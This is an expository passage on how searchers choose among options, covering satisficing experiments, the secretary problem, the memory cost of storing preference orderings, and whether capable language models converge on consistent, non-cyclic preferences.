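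In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin tested how people stop searching. They had students choose from lists of 10, 20 or 40 sums of money, each written out as arithmetic such as "seven plus three minus two". Without a time limit, the students missed the best option 38% of the time and fell short of it by an average of $3.12 per round. In another version, the computer paid out whatever a student had selected at a random, unannounced moment, so students had a reason to keep the best sum they had found selected throughout. For almost 70% of them, more than 90% of recorded choices were consistent with switching only to larger sums.

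Most students stopped early if and only if they had found a sum above some fixed level, as the economist Herbert Simon suggested in 1955. He called this satisficing. But the levels rose with the length of the list and the difficulty of the sums. In the standard model, the length makes no difference, and harder sums should lower the level because checking each one takes more effort. The optimal level also falls over time in the version with random payment, but Caplin and colleagues found no sign that the students' levels fell. They suggest that the students were following a rule of thumb instead of calculating the best place to stop.

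Satisficing needs only a comparator and a benchmark, like the reference weight for the rocks. It also works when comparisons form cycles, because if the searcher compares each option only with the benchmark, every option is either good enough or not, whatever the results of other comparisons would be. Rubinstein and Salant treat a satisficer who takes the first good enough option, or the last option if none is good enough, as having a consistent ranking with just two levels. If D is the benchmark for the four plans, this searcher takes whichever of A, B and D comes first. The searcher can apply the benchmark using comparisons alone, but needs magnitudes to set it at the best level.

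The secretary problem is a stopping problem that can be solved using ranks alone. An employer interviews *n* candidates in random order, must accept or reject each on the spot, and wants to maximize the chance of hiring the best one. For large *n*, the optimal policy is to reject the first 37% and then hire the first candidate who is better than everyone before. This succeeds about 37% of the time. With four candidates, the employer should reject the first and hire the next one who is better, which finds the best candidate 11 times out of 24.

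The employer can search by comparison alone because the goal is to hire the best candidate and interviews are free. The employer gains nothing by hiring the second-best candidate, and doesn't care how much better the best one is. If interviews cost money, the employer would have to know how much a better candidate was worth.

### What it costs to store an ordering

Another argument for scores is that they take less memory. Recording an ordering of 1,000 options takes about 8,530 bits, one for each yes-or-no answer needed to sort them. If the verdicts on the 499,500 pairs need not be consistent, recording them takes one bit per pair, nearly 60 times as much. So a system with limited memory would seem to have a reason to keep its preferences consistent.

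*A million answers to twenty questions* (Mandler, Manzini and Mariotti, 2008) shows that a short checklist can represent an ordering. In its example, a car buyer checks for properties in sequence: under a certain price, then with a manual gearbox, then a sports car, then Italian, then red. At each step he drops the cars that lack the property, unless this would leave none. He never computes a score or compares two cars, but he chooses as if he had a complete and transitive ranking.

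The buyer's choices fit a score made by writing 1 for each property a car has and 0 for each it lacks, then reading the digits as a binary number. Ten properties are enough to separate 1,000 levels of preference, and 20 can separate a million. Recording whether each of 1,000 cars has each of ten properties would take 10,000 bits, not much more than the minimum. Usually the buyer doesn't need to record even that, because he can check a property, such as whether a car is red, when he sees the car.

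A comparator doesn't have to store its results if it can compute them when needed. A majority rule based on three rankings of 1,000 plans needs to store only those rankings, which take about 25,600 bits, and it can still produce cycles throughout the list. Tversky's rule for choosing between gambles fits in one sentence and also produces cycles. A system can therefore save memory by using short rules, but those rules may be inconsistent.

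Scores are more clearly useful when a system has to rank many options and uses the ranking repeatedly. Sorting 1,000 options by pairwise comparison can take more than eight comparisons per option, whereas a system that can score options individually evaluates each one only once. Adding another option then takes one evaluation instead of about ten comparisons. For a single search, this advantage disappears, because a scan needs only 999 comparisons. A scan also needs to remember just one option at a time, and Yildiz cites an argument by Salant that it is the only choice procedure with this property.

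### Whether capable searchers become consistent

There are reasons to expect capable searchers to converge on one ordering, but they don't settle the matter. Traders could exploit an agent whose comparisons form cycles, but this puts no pressure on an agent that nobody tries to exploit. Larger language models show fewer cycles, although the measurements come from fixed sets of questions. Scores save work, but they save little for an agent that searches each list only once.

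The rival view is that a searcher becomes consistent only as far as its tasks require. If a system is rewarded for the option it returns, training will mostly correct the comparisons that change the result. When one option beats all the others, a scan returns it regardless of how the others compare with each other, so cycles among them could survive any amount of training on that list. But an option that is mediocre in one list may be the best in another, so training on varied lists would tend to correct more of the comparisons.

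NicholasKees and janus describe a feature of transformers, the networks behind most language models, that could make comparisons less consistent. Within a single prediction, information passes only upwards through layers that each have their own weights. To evaluate options at several points in a search, the model would have to learn a separate copy of its evaluation function for each point. If the copies differed, the result of comparing two options could depend on which copies were used. This applies less to a model that reasons in text before it answers, because it can reuse the same weights at every step.

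Evidence for convergence would have to show that stronger systems return the same option, or equally good ones, when they search long lists of similar options in different orders, even without averaging their answers. The cause would still be uncertain. Researchers could train two groups of otherwise similar systems, one on tasks where inconsistent choices lead to losses and one on tasks where they don't. If both became equally consistent, exploitation could not be the main reason.

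Evidence from inside a system would be stronger still. If a network gives each option a value, researchers should be able to raise that value and see the option start to beat rivals that used to beat it narrowly. A quantity that merely correlates with the verdicts is not enough. NicholasKees and janus make this point about a study of the chess program AlphaZero, in which researchers trained a detector for how safe the king is. The detector might have been responding to something else, such as the number of pieces on the board.

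To support the rival view, researchers would need to find a highly capable system whose comparisons still form cycles when they repeat the questions, swap the order of the options, describe the options fully and give the system time to think. The cycles should also run in the same direction each time, since random errors would produce cycles in both directions. And the system would have to do as well at its tasks as a similar one without cycles. If the cycles disappeared once the system had more time to think, that would be evidence for convergence instead.
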